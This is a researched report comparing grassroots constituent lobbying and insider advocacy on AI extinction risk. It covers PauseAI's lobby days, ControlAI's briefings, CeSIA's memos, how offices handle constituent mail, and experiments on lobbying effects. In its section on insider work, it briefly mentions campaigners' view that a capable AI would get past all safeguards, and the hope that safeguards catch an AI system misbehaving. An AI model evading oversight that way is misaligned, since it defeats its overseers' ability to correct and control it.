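# Grassroots Constituent Lobbying and Insider Advocacy on AI Risk

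## How the two kinds of lobbying work and who does them

Lobbying means trying to influence what legislators and officials decide. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, lobby governments in two main ways. In constituent lobbying, voters contact or meet the legislators who represent them and ask for a specific action, usually with a campaign group organising them. In insider advocacy, experts or professional advocates work directly, and often privately, with legislators, their staff or officials.

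PauseAI started in 2023 and organises volunteers who want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its organisers believe that politicians will not act until a bloc of voters cares about the risk, so they are trying to build one. PauseAI US, the American non-profit, is largely separate from the global organisation. Vael Gates founded a newer American group, Humans in Control, in January 2026. It recruits volunteers to support a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

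ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In March 2026, it reported having a team of fewer than 15 people and campaigns in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany (ControlAI, 2026). The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) works mainly with ministerial offices in Paris and with international bodies. Its co-founder Charbel-Raphaël Segerie estimates that about 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each sent to a single policymaker.

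The channels differ in whether the speaker is a voter or a professional, whether the listener is a legislator, a staffer or an executive official, and whether anyone else learns of the contact. These features combine in more ways than the expected pairings of voters approaching legislators openly and experts approaching officials privately.

| Activity | Who speaks | Who listens | Public or private |
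|---|---|---|---|
| Email through a contact tool | A voter, often in a group's words | Junior staff in a legislator's office | Private message, public campaign |
| Lobby-day meeting | Volunteers with some training | Usually a staffer | Private meeting, public campaign |
| ControlAI briefing in Westminster | Paid staff | Usually the MP or peer in person | Private meeting, public list of supporters |
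| CeSIA memo | An expert | An adviser or official | Private |
| Expert in a government post | A government employee | Colleagues and superiors | Public post, private advice |

ControlAI does both kinds of lobbying. The page about its British work lists briefings for parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and advice on a 2026 amendment that would let ministers order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The same page offers voters local chapters to join and a tool for writing to their MP. In the US, ControlAI briefs members of Congress and their staff, and helps citizens send them messages.

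### A lobby day from start to finish

A lobby day brings trained volunteers to a legislature for pre-arranged meetings with their own representatives' offices. PauseAI US organised one, called PauseCon, in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. It offered applicants workshops, meetings with their own House and Senate offices, and a demonstration at the Capitol. Every voter in a US state has one representative and two senators, so each participant could visit up to three offices.

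PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, written by PauseAI US organising director Felix De Simone, recommends allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting, and telephoning any office that has not replied within two weeks. It also advises asking for the Washington office, because policy staff work there, while district offices mostly help residents with individual problems. PauseCon volunteers did not have to book their own meetings. De Simone scheduled them for at least sixty people, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a first-hand account by a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employee who attended in a personal capacity. MIRI opposes building superhuman AI.

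Participants spent the weekend preparing. They made signs, heard local organisers describe their methods (one had approached people queuing at a music festival) and took a lobbying workshop. The trainers told them to be polite, strictly obey the law and be frank about their fears. The trainers' long-term aim was to shift the Overton window, the range of policies politicians consider acceptable to propose, to include a treaty halting frontier AI. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director and a guest speaker, suggested saying "multilateral agreement" because a treaty in the strict sense needs Senate ratification. The MIRI employee noted that "treaty" fits on a sign and thought Leahy's precision suited a think-tank expert better than a worried constituent.

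The volunteers went to the offices on Monday and Tuesday. De Simone's guide divides a typical half-hour meeting into five minutes of introductions, ten on the problem and a personal story about it, five on the request, and ten of questions about the legislator's own views and priorities. Staff usually take the meeting instead of the legislator. At PauseCon, a constituent led the conversation in the office of Representative Robert Menendez of New Jersey, while the MIRI employee, who lives elsewhere, sat in. When an office had no free slot, volunteers dropped in, left material and collected a contact for later. Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas had agreed to meet a group in person, but she had to vote and could only say hello. De Simone attended that meeting in place of a constituent who could not come and brought the MIRI employee, so two professionals spoke instead of a constituent.

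Volunteers first asked every office to support a global treaty to halt frontier AI development and to say publicly that AI poses a risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the previous September. They also asked legislators on the foreign affairs and commerce committees to hold a hearing, and asked those on the Senate commerce committee to push for a floor vote on the bill as well. Because staffers can rarely commit a legislator on the spot, the guide prescribes a thank-you email right after the meeting that restates the request, a second email two weeks later to ask where the legislator stands, and another meeting after four weeks or more.

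The demonstration took place on the Monday, from 4 to 6 p.m., on the west lawn of the Capitol. PauseAI had arranged a permit with the Capitol Police. De Simone, in *A future worth fighting for*, counted close to 100 people there and participants from 18 states in the meetings. The MIRI employee saw little sign that the rally drew outside attention and valued it mostly for bringing the volunteers closer together.

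### Contact tools and the mail they produce

Few voters will travel to a capital, but using a "contact your MP" tool takes far less effort. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* advertises a three-step process that takes one to three minutes, with a choice of email, letter or call. In the UK, the voter types in a postcode, and the software finds the MP and generates the text. ControlAI's *Write to your MP* produces an email, while the group posts a paper letter on behalf of voters who use its *Mail your MP*. PauseAI's *Email Builder* leaves more to the sender, who picks an action for the recipient, such as organising a debate, fills in the placeholders and is encouraged to add a personal reason for caring. Voters can also use general-purpose services such as Resistbot. Users of its *Push for congressional regulation of AI* send a text message to sign a letter that another user wrote on 30 September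 2026 supporting two bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

An intern or junior staffer is usually the first to handle a message sent to a congressional office. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* describes the usual process. Staff check that the sender lives in the district, log the message in a database, group it with similar ones and assign it to someone. A legislative correspondent then looks for an existing reply on the subject. If there is none, the office has to draft one, which the legislative director and chief of staff almost always need to approve. So the first batch of letters about superintelligence may get more attention from senior staff than later batches, which get a stock reply. Staffers estimate that at least two-thirds of incoming messages are form emails.

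Legislators may see very little of this mail. The Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices on how to run themselves, recommends in *5 Core Elements of a Successful Mail Program* that members review only major or controversial letters and those to important people. It considers a week a reasonable target for stock replies and two to four weeks for newly written ones, though in its experience many messages wait three months or longer.

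Policy staff mostly see constituents' messages through a mail report, an internal summary that most offices compile weekly. For *Managing constituent correspondence*, Claire Abernathy surveyed 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014 and found that they differed widely in what they recorded. Nearly all (95%) recorded every letter and email, 79% recorded phone calls, and fewer than one in ten recorded messages sent through Facebook or Twitter. While 89% tagged the issue, only 65% noted which side the constituent took. About half the offices listed only the top issues in their mail reports, and 17% listed none. Only nine offices said they broke the totals down into for and against. In many offices, then, a message asking for a ban on superintelligence could be counted under "AI" together with one asking Congress to leave the industry alone.

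The survey is old. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that congressional staff now use AI to help sort constituent mail, and that both chambers have approved chatbots for official work.

British MPs have smaller teams and different priorities. In *Casework Crisis* (2026), Lilly separates casework, meaning requests for help with a constituent's own problem, from policy and campaign mail. Campaign mail usually fills more of the inbox, but offices generally put people who need urgent help first. The office of Tracy Gilbert MP, which receives over 400 emails a week, aims to answer individual messages within 10 days and campaign messages within 28, and warns that bulk correspondence may take longer. In a study described by PoliticsHome, researchers sent MPs short policy questions, and 63% sent a holding reply and 46% a substantive one. An MP can also pass a voter's question to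 the responsible minister. Departments have 20 working days to reply to MPs and peers and met that target in 79% of cases in 2024, according to the government's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2024*.

### How insiders work

Segerie did public campaigning before he turned to ministerial offices, and he describes three stances an advocate can take in meetings with policymakers. In the first, which he calls the bazooka, the advocate delivers a prepared briefing regardless of what the listener currently needs, assuming there may be no second meeting.

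The second stance is that of the useful assistant. The advocate starts by finding out what the official is working on, then might send a short note on a question that puzzles the official or introduce someone worth knowing, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophic risk. In a typical memo, the advocate points out that the official can back a measure at no political risk because another official document already uses the same wording. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the advocate's real concern. By then the advocate has reached the third stance, that of a trusted adviser whose warnings are taken seriously. Segerie adds that the adviser must eventually voice those warnings or risk becoming a sycophant.

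The right stance depends partly on how many people an advocate can lobby. A parliament has hundreds of members, so an advocate can recover from a bad meeting. Segerie estimates that perhaps three or four people in the executive matter on AI, and that they all know one another. His example of patient assistance is the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which AI companies publish answers to a list of questions. CeSIA worked on the questions and, by his account, made sure they covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a model's risks become unreasonable.

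In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez describes securing ControlAI's briefings in Westminster by emailing parliamentarians she did not know and following up relentlessly until they answered. Each briefing lasts 45 minutes. She shows the list of Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, explains what worries them, asks the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's campaign statement, and tries to leave with the name of a colleague to approach next. But she also tells advocates to let the other person talk. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), García Martínez recalls worrying about the time while an MP queued to buy her and a colleague coffee. Her colleague had accepted the offer deliberately, because advocates who rush through their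 talking points and leave do not build a relationship.

These briefings are part of a method that anyone may copy. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to design policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and the second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process and persuade them to take a position. These people include ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society as well as lawmakers. ControlAI's *How to Help* tells organisations to identify the officials responsible for AI, email those with public addresses, use their networks to reach the others, and give them a ready-made policy brief. Individuals mainly get the contact tool, so the plan has both a professional and a voter version of the same approach.

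Other insiders take government jobs or help experts get them. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that was founded with over $80 million from Open Philanthropy and placed several fellows in the US Department of Commerce under President Biden. ControlAI criticizes such placements because it thinks they concentrate influence in a few hands. Segerie, by contrast, recommends that people worried about AI consider working in their own governments.

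### What they ask for, and who could grant it

The largest request is ControlAI's call for countries to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and of dangerous precursors, such as AI that automates AI research. ControlAI also wants countries to license advanced development until an international treaty enforces the ban everywhere. It does not support moratoriums on data centres because it thinks they do not reduce the extinction risk. PauseAI US wants the international treaty to come first.

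Segerie gives transparency rules and mandatory incident reporting as examples of more modest requests with a serious chance of adoption. He attributes part of the difference between insiders and campaigners for a ban to a technical disagreement. Insiders tend to think that many imperfect safeguards combined will provide much of the protection needed, while the campaigners tend to think that a sufficiently capable AI would get past all of them.

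However, the kind of lobbying does not determine how much advocates ask for. PauseAI US volunteers brought a moderate bill as a fallback, and Segerie himself initiated a public call for international red lines on AI. In its British statement, ControlAI asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez moved on to arguing for prohibition as parliamentarians learned about the subject. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also invites MPs and peers to introduce a draft bill it has already presented to No. 10.

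The people who can grant such requests differ between political systems. A backbench MP, who holds no government or opposition post, can question ministers, propose amendments and vote, but has limited power to change policy alone. A member of Congress can introduce bills without belonging to the government, and has more influence with a seat on the relevant committee, especially in the majority party. A ministerial adviser has no vote but can influence what the minister proposes or how a department applies a law while that minister stays in office.

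## The arguments for and against each channel

### The case for organising voters

Legislators want to keep their seats, so they watch for issues on which voters might reward or punish them. Writing a letter or giving up a morning for a meeting takes more effort than telling a pollster that AI is worrying, and so reveals stronger feeling. If enough voters do it, a legislator should come to see action on AI risk as the politically safer choice. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, made this case in 2023, and PauseAI tells volunteers that members of Congress want to hear from constituents partly to decide which bills to prioritise. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* (2026), by the founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, describes spending two to six hours a week on the same theory, trying to show members of Congress that a broad range of constituents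 care about the risk.

It is less clear that voters care enough. Elmore cited a 2023 poll in which 76% of US adults worried about extinction risks from AI and 82% wanted to go slowly, but the pollster had raised the subject. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Segerie observes that AI barely appears in most polls of voters' most important issues, although its salience is climbing fast. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, offered some reasons in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025): most people enjoy their chatbots, the harms so far are scattered, and no disaster has yet done for AI what Chernobyl did for nuclear power. De Simone answers in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) that a pause is already popular and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action.

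Constituents may also be freer to talk openly about extinction, because they don't need officials to invite them back. Professional advocates do, which tempts them to leave out whatever sounds extreme. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed his call for red lines. The text named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one would stop reading. After two weeks of deliberation, CeSIA sent its own submission, which named the risks.

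By around the end of 2024, De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices. Many were hearing about loss of control for the first time, and he found them more receptive than one might expect, occasionally even to a pause. But he is a professional and chose his words carefully, presenting a pause as "pro-safe innovation" and comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power. His meetings are better evidence that offices will listen to the subject than that voters are the best people to raise it. Speaking plainly about extinction may also put off the volunteers a campaign needs. In a Social Change Lab trial, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), extinction was the AI harm that least moved British adults to act. A group might therefore need different messages for recruiting volunteers and for meeting congressional offices.

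Durability is another reason to organise voters. Voters are still there after an election, while ministers and their advisers leave and are replaced by people who owe nothing to the advocates who briefed their predecessors. So a policy with public support should be harder for a hostile government to drop, as Segerie accepts. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, sees a drawback to this durability in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). People join a movement for a particular demand and often regard a change of demand as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of training compute, would by now be defending something unworkable. Elmore had already suggested that campaigners convey what a law should achieve and specialists work out the text. That approach suits a demand such as "do not build AI that we cannot control" much better than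 a numerical threshold.

The last argument for voters is that if experts cannot match the industry's money and access, they need allies whose strength does not come from money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Michael Beckel of the campaign-finance group Issue One told WYSU (2026) that such spending helps determine who takes part when Congress writes legislation. Companies also have better access in Brussels. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission figures held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory count cited by Segerie. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argued in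 Transformer that AI safety will always be weaker than the industry unless it joins forces with organised constituencies.

However, the experts may not stay poor. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies, many of whom want stricter safety policy, to become very rich when those companies go public. He also thinks political money buys less than either side hopes. Leading the Future and Public First, a network of committees that supports safety legislation, fought over Alex Bores's candidacy in a 2026 Democratic primary in New York. By Leicht's account, even $19 million was not enough to get Bores elected. He concludes that once voters care enough about AI, the merits of a position matter more than the money behind it, which is close to what the organisers believe.

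### The case against a mass movement

Leicht nevertheless opposes building a movement. He observes that technical arguments about loss of control have never drawn a crowd, so organisers who want one must appeal to people worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general. These concerns will tend to take over because they are easier to campaign on. Leaders will struggle to bring members back to the original goal because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall the way they can count road deaths. Leicht therefore expects the movement to press for crude proposals, and politicians to respond with rules that satisfy the general demand for regulation but do little for safety. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expressed a similar worry to Transformer, citing data centres' water use, on which safety advocates and other critics of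 AI already disagree.

Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, thinks many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (2025), which she wrote with Markus Ostarek and Sam Nadel, makes nearly the opposite case to Leicht's. It argues that social movements may be especially well suited to respond to AI because the technology develops quickly and unpredictably and affects so much. Rogers points to the climate movement, where groups with very different methods hold together because they all want to slow warming. But she is unsure whether the groups concerned about AI could agree on any such goal.

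Showing that the public can understand AI risk answers only part of Leicht's argument, because people can understand loss of control and still care more about their jobs. PauseAI US tries to deal with this by admitting anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for concern. McCoy would deliberately include the other concerns, because he thinks lost jobs, surveillance and extinction risk all result from a few investors and executives whom nobody holds to account.

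#### Looking bought

Politicians treat a campaign of a few thousand people as a sign of what millions of others think, and care little about the participants' own votes. They discount that sign if a donor paid for the campaign. Leicht infers that funding a movement could also discredit the people who would have complained anyway. His example is the 2025 vote in which 99 senators rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The opposition on the populist right, whose best-known voices were Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, looked genuine to them. Leicht thinks it would have influenced them less if AI safety groups had spent the previous months organising it, and adds that PauseAI's part was too small to matter.

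The Dossier's polemic *Astroturf and EA Dollars* (2026) accuses Humans First of being a fake grassroots group built by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funded much early AI safety work. Critics can also point to some campaigners' use of paid promotion. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator had brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel had received about 8,000 in 2025 and 2026.

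Astroturfing, strictly speaking, involves a disguise, whereas PauseAI and Humans in Control recruit under their own names, and the volunteer who meets a representative's staff really does vote in the district. But Leicht's argument applies even if a campaign only looks manufactured. Replying to an angry reader, Leicht explained that he doesn't object to citizens engaging with the issue, only to strategists incubating that engagement. By that standard, an unpaid group in Pittsburgh is fine and a national programme with large donors is suspect, even if their members say the same things to the same offices. Humans in Control seeks small recurring donations to broaden its support. It refuses money from founders and top executives of frontier AI companies but accepts it from the companies' other employees, so a critic could still find an industry connection.

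#### Guilt by association

Most people, including most politicians, know little about AI safety, so they may form their view of it from whatever they see first, which is likely to be a protest. Opponents can then blame careful experts for the protesters' worst behavior, especially if both groups depend on the same funders. Leicht concludes that expert advocates would lose credibility, one of their few assets.

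Rogers thinks a radical group can help or harm moderate ones. Insulate Britain became unpopular by blocking major roads, and said its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab's research credits the protests with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups later won policy changes. She sees the danger in violence, because it can tarnish everyone. In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but Transformer and others could hardly avoid mentioning the group in their coverage.

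Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, provided that outsiders can easily tell them apart, so the disagreement is largely about whether outsiders can. Elmore, who used to work in animal advocacy, points out that one animal organisation celebrated the meat producer Tyson Foods investing in a clean-meat company while another targeted Tyson in social media campaigns. But those groups had separate names and roles. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), one reader doubted that the public distinguishes even between PauseAI and PauseAI US, and thought that a good deed by either would reflect well on the other. If so, a misdeed by either would presumably also harm the other's reputation.

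#### Polarisation and the neglected small measure

Elmore considers politicisation the biggest danger of public advocacy. If one party adopts a cause, legislators in the other may oppose it out of loyalty, and a campaign that needs both parties fails. She imagined that if Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, his opponents would immediately reject the phrase and anyone who used it. De Simone, who watched this happen to climate policy, says that PauseAI US must avoid it at all costs. Both still favour speaking out, Elmore because she expects AI to become a party issue whether or not safety advocates take part. She recommends a coalition too diverse for anyone to assign to one side. Leicht shares the aim but wants separate organisations for different political camps, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and each senator has to explain it to different voters.

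Segerie thinks that campaigners who devote themselves to a moratorium sometimes pass up modest measures that could become law. But some do pursue such measures. PauseAI US has its fallback bill, and *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK* (2026) describes a PauseAI UK campaign for a law making AI companies liable for damage their models cause, with an open letter to the prime minister and a policy briefing. Elmore would add that the large demand helps the small one by making it look moderate. This is plausible, but it only works if someone with access to policymakers proposes the small one.

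### The case for working inside, and its costs

Many decisions about AI never come before a parliament. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems or to models that a company uses only internally, and ministers and diplomats negotiate international agreements. Even where a law exists, its effect depends on whether officials enforce it. Because few people make these decisions, convincing one of them should achieve more than convincing a typical legislator. Segerie estimates that roughly 100 to 1,000 people matter worldwide, including senior advisers and some journalists, and that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

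He also names one of the strongest objections, which is that access depends on who holds office and will probably disappear when they lose it, as did some of what insiders won under President Biden. An advocate who has spent two years winning over three advisers may then have to start again, while one who has briefed 100 legislators from several parties will still know many of them.

The second argument for insiders is that persuasion takes time. Segerie expects almost nothing from a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities. People are more likely to change their minds after hearing the same message repeatedly from sources they consider independent. An insider who gives officials useful help at least gets more meetings in which to repeat the message.

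But patience can lead advisers to keep quiet, because the longer they have worked for a good relationship, the more they have to lose by raising an unwelcome subject. Segerie sees the temptation, and CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. A critic who works in French AI policy added that private advice goes uncorrected. Someone will usually attack a bad argument in a public campaign, but nobody else may ever read a bad memo to a minister. With only three or four important people in the executive, one poor adviser could ruin the channel for everyone. Earlier, when the critic doubted how much CeSIA had achieved, Segerie had said that anyone can check, or soon will be able to, the few outcomes he credits to it, such as its amendments to the Hiroshima process. That helps outsiders judge CeSIA's results, but not the advice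 it gives in private. The critic wanted insiders to explain their reasoning openly, so that people would trust them for being right.

Insiders can also supply policy detail that a crowd cannot. An official who has agreed to act needs wording that fits existing law, usually soon. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* (2025), Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests two ways to prepare. Advocates can design measures that reduce AI risk and also serve something the government already wants, such as protecting infrastructure from cyberattack, though Whittlestone insists that the overlap must be genuine. They can also write blueprints for rules that no government would pass today and keep them ready for the months after an incident.

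Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, thinks such caution has kept insiders within the Overton window. Segerie judges his own work partly by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour objects that officials adopt language they already find acceptable, so the count can rise without anyone changing their mind. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he recalls experts warning ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or superintelligence. In his experience, they could, but most had never heard of either, and persuading them was the easiest step once someone had told them. He wants policy organisations to stop talking about the Overton window until they have informed the politicians.

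Alfour's evidence is that 112 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign. One commenter replied that only 35 of them were in the House of Commons and that signing a statement takes little commitment. Another thought that lawmakers would need real conviction to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour has shown that politicians will listen to and sign a statement about extinction, which is more than his critics expected, but the experts' warning might still hold for legislation. Segerie takes the criticism of his measure seriously. His best defence of incremental work is that some added safeguards can catch an AI system misbehaving, and that such evidence would increase political will.

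### Britain, France and the United States

Segerie thinks that whether the executive or the legislature deserves more attention depends on the country. In Britain, the prime minister comes from Parliament, party platforms shape policy, and backbenchers acting together can force the government to act. An MP whom ControlAI briefs this year could be a minister in three years. It therefore makes sense in Britain to brief hundreds of MPs while their constituents write to them.

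The French elect their president directly, and the president appoints the prime minister, who is usually not a member of parliament. Much of the country's AI law comes from the EU, which leaves national legislators less to decide. Segerie would rather talk to the two or three people who matter in the executive than try to persuade the whole parliament, although with three times the staff he would assign a third of them to parliamentary work. But he also says that the European Parliament, some of whose members French voters elect, was decisive in passing the AI Act. The executive therefore became so important only after the legislators had finished.

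It is harder to say which channel suits the United States. Congress can write its own bills, and Segerie notes how much one state legislator, Scott Wiener, did for California's frontier AI law. But by July 2026 Leicht was describing federal policy as licensing by executive fiat, with no involvement from Congress. This should favour insiders who know which officials make the decisions, but Leicht had reported in September 2025 that senior administration officials were tracking AI safety funding and readily dismissing advice they could link to its major donors.

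Humans in Control wants voters to influence the executive instead. Its volunteers plan to question candidates in the presidential primaries, while their positions are still forming, so that whoever wins in 2028 acts on AI early in 2029. This is an exception to the usual approach, in which voters lobby legislatures and experts advise ministries. The choice of channel therefore depends on the party in power and the stage a policy has reached, as well as on the country. Advocates need legislators to support a law before it passes and officials to apply it afterwards.

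### When the channels help each other and when they do not

Hardly anyone thinks one channel is enough. Humans in Control says that grassroots pressure cannot produce an international agreement without policy development, technical expertise and diplomacy. Segerie commissioned a poll that found the French nine to one in favour of AI red lines, and uses it to tell advisers that they can support a measure without political risk. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an organiser replying for PauseAI told a researcher that the group's meetings with politicians could not work without technical research to cite. The argument for combining the channels is that voters can make an issue matter to a politician but rarely know what to put in the bill, so they need experts, who know this but cannot make the issue matter themselves.

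Some groups use both channels. ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* (2026) describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy organisation, helped gather over 25,000 petitions against federal legislation that would override state AI laws. More than 3,000 came from the districts of the three representatives who lead the Democratic AI Commission. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, points to the earlier example of British abolitionism, which combined lobbying in Parliament with a growing public following. The abolitionists took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery, which would be too slow if superintelligence arrives soon.

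The channels would undermine each other if officials could not tell the groups apart and punished experts for what protesters did. The same would happen if staff discounted all organised mail, since the campaign would then run the risks Leicht describes and gain nothing. Insiders could also undermine voters who are asking for a ban by assuring a minister that a reporting rule is enough.

The two sides can also want different things from the same bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan presented a draft that would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many other state laws on AI development. Leicht thought the safety gains were real and the trade worth discussing. But safety groups had allied with unions and child-safety campaigners to defeat the 2025 moratorium, and most of those allies would never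 give up state laws for a narrow gain on catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, and Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a joint letter whose signatories included unions. Leicht admits that the bill would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next legislator with an unorthodox compromise may now expect an advertising campaign. He says the coalition believes that rising public concern will bring a better offer. The alliance made safety groups strong enough to block a bill, but if no better offer comes, they will have lost the chance to negotiate because of it.

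## What experiments and staff surveys show

Lobbyists tend to contact legislators who are already inclined to agree with them, so a favorable vote after a meeting is poor evidence that the meeting mattered. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) finds this pattern in Congress, where conservative groups are more likely to lobby members from conservative districts. It uses campaign contributions as a proxy for lobbying contacts and estimates only modest effects on votes. Researchers avoid this problem in field experiments by randomly choosing which legislators to contact. They have run most of these experiments in US state legislatures, on subjects such as bullying and veterans' benefits.

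### Emails and calls from voters

In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, worked with groups already campaigning for a bill in New Hampshire. Volunteers emailed randomly chosen state legislators. These legislators received only about three messages each on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, yet the campaign raised the share voting for the bill by 20 percentage points, a statistically significant difference.

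*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) tested whether phone calls from constituents affect how legislators vote. In 2011, a school health alliance in Michigan wanted a law requiring every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. The researchers grouped legislators by party, chamber, district and past votes, then randomly assigned each to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm rang voters, described the bill and connected those who agreed straight to their legislator's office. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

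A target of 65 calls had no more effect than a target of 22. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear so rarely from voters about ordinary bills that a few calls are enough. He found no reliable difference in the calls' effect between parties or between safe and competitive seats. But Michigan has only 148 legislators, so the experiment could easily have missed such differences, and the 12-point estimate is also rough. Bergan expects calls to matter less on issues that get more publicity and divide the parties more clearly.

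*Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?* (Wynes, Kotcher and Donner, 2021) tested a much smaller request. Constituents emailed 335 Canadian MPs and asked them to post a pro-climate message on Twitter. Only one MP posted the suggested text. Across 18,776 coded tweets, MPs who received more emails posted somewhat more in favour of climate action, but the relationship was only marginally significant. Presenting climate change as a threat to health worked no better than the usual environmental message.

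However, Wynes, Dickau and colleagues (2023) found no link between how often members of Congress tweeted about climate and how they voted on it (*Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators*). The Canadian emails could therefore have influenced votes without producing tweets, and a campaign that wins many supportive statements may not have changed any votes.

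### Briefings from lobbyists and staff

A 2020 experiment by Alan Yan comes closest to directly comparing constituent lobbying with insider advocacy. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) summarises it as finding that a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but that there was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them.

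Expert information can still change positions. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which state legislators received research on pending bills. The research raised cosponsorship, a public sign of support, by 60%. This was only about five percentage points, because few legislators cosponsored any given bill to begin with. Support fell for one bill when the research was critical of it.

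The effect also spread to legislators' officemates. Most legislators shared a suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, estimates that for every ten legislators persuaded by the research, eight of their officemates also came to support the bill. The officemates usually moved some weeks later, as if they were copying a colleague's position. This supports ControlAI's habit of asking each parliamentarian to name another to approach. But the officemates already knew and trusted each other, which may not be true of a parliamentarian and the colleague they name.

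Camp and colleagues wanted to know whether lobbyists could have the same effect with similar information. They worked with three people who had good relationships in their legislatures: a disabled veteran who advocated for other veterans, a college's in-house lobbyist and the president of a trade association for colleges.

| Date and state | Contact | Legislators | Outcome | Effect in percentage points (standard error) |
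|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, South | Veteran's briefing in person | 81 | Cosponsorship | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 2016, South | Legislative staffer's briefing in person | Same 81 | Cosponsorship | 4.0 (3.1) |
| 2016, Northeast | College lobbyist's research sheet by email | 210 | Supportive tweet | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 2017, Northeast | The same lobbyist's sheet by email and post | 206 | Supportive tweet | −0.9 (1.7) |
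| 2018, Northeast | Association president's email | 196 | Supportive tweet | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of these estimates can be distinguished from zero, which would require an estimate about twice its standard error. The results for the veteran and the college lobbyist rule out increases of more than about three points. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, although dozens of colleges had also met legislators at an advocacy day.

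Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate, but their evidence is weaker than it first looks. Legislators supported 26.7% of the bills on which the staffer was assigned to brief them, against 16.3% in the control group, but by chance the staffer had been assigned more of the bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduces the difference to four points. *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer 2018) reports a similar drop, from 16.7 points to 4.4, after adjusting for the bills and legislators involved. The 2018 study makes it more likely that the staffer's briefings had a real effect, but whether legislators trust a staffer more than an advocate remains uncertain. If they do, that would favour placing experts in government jobs over briefing officials from outside.

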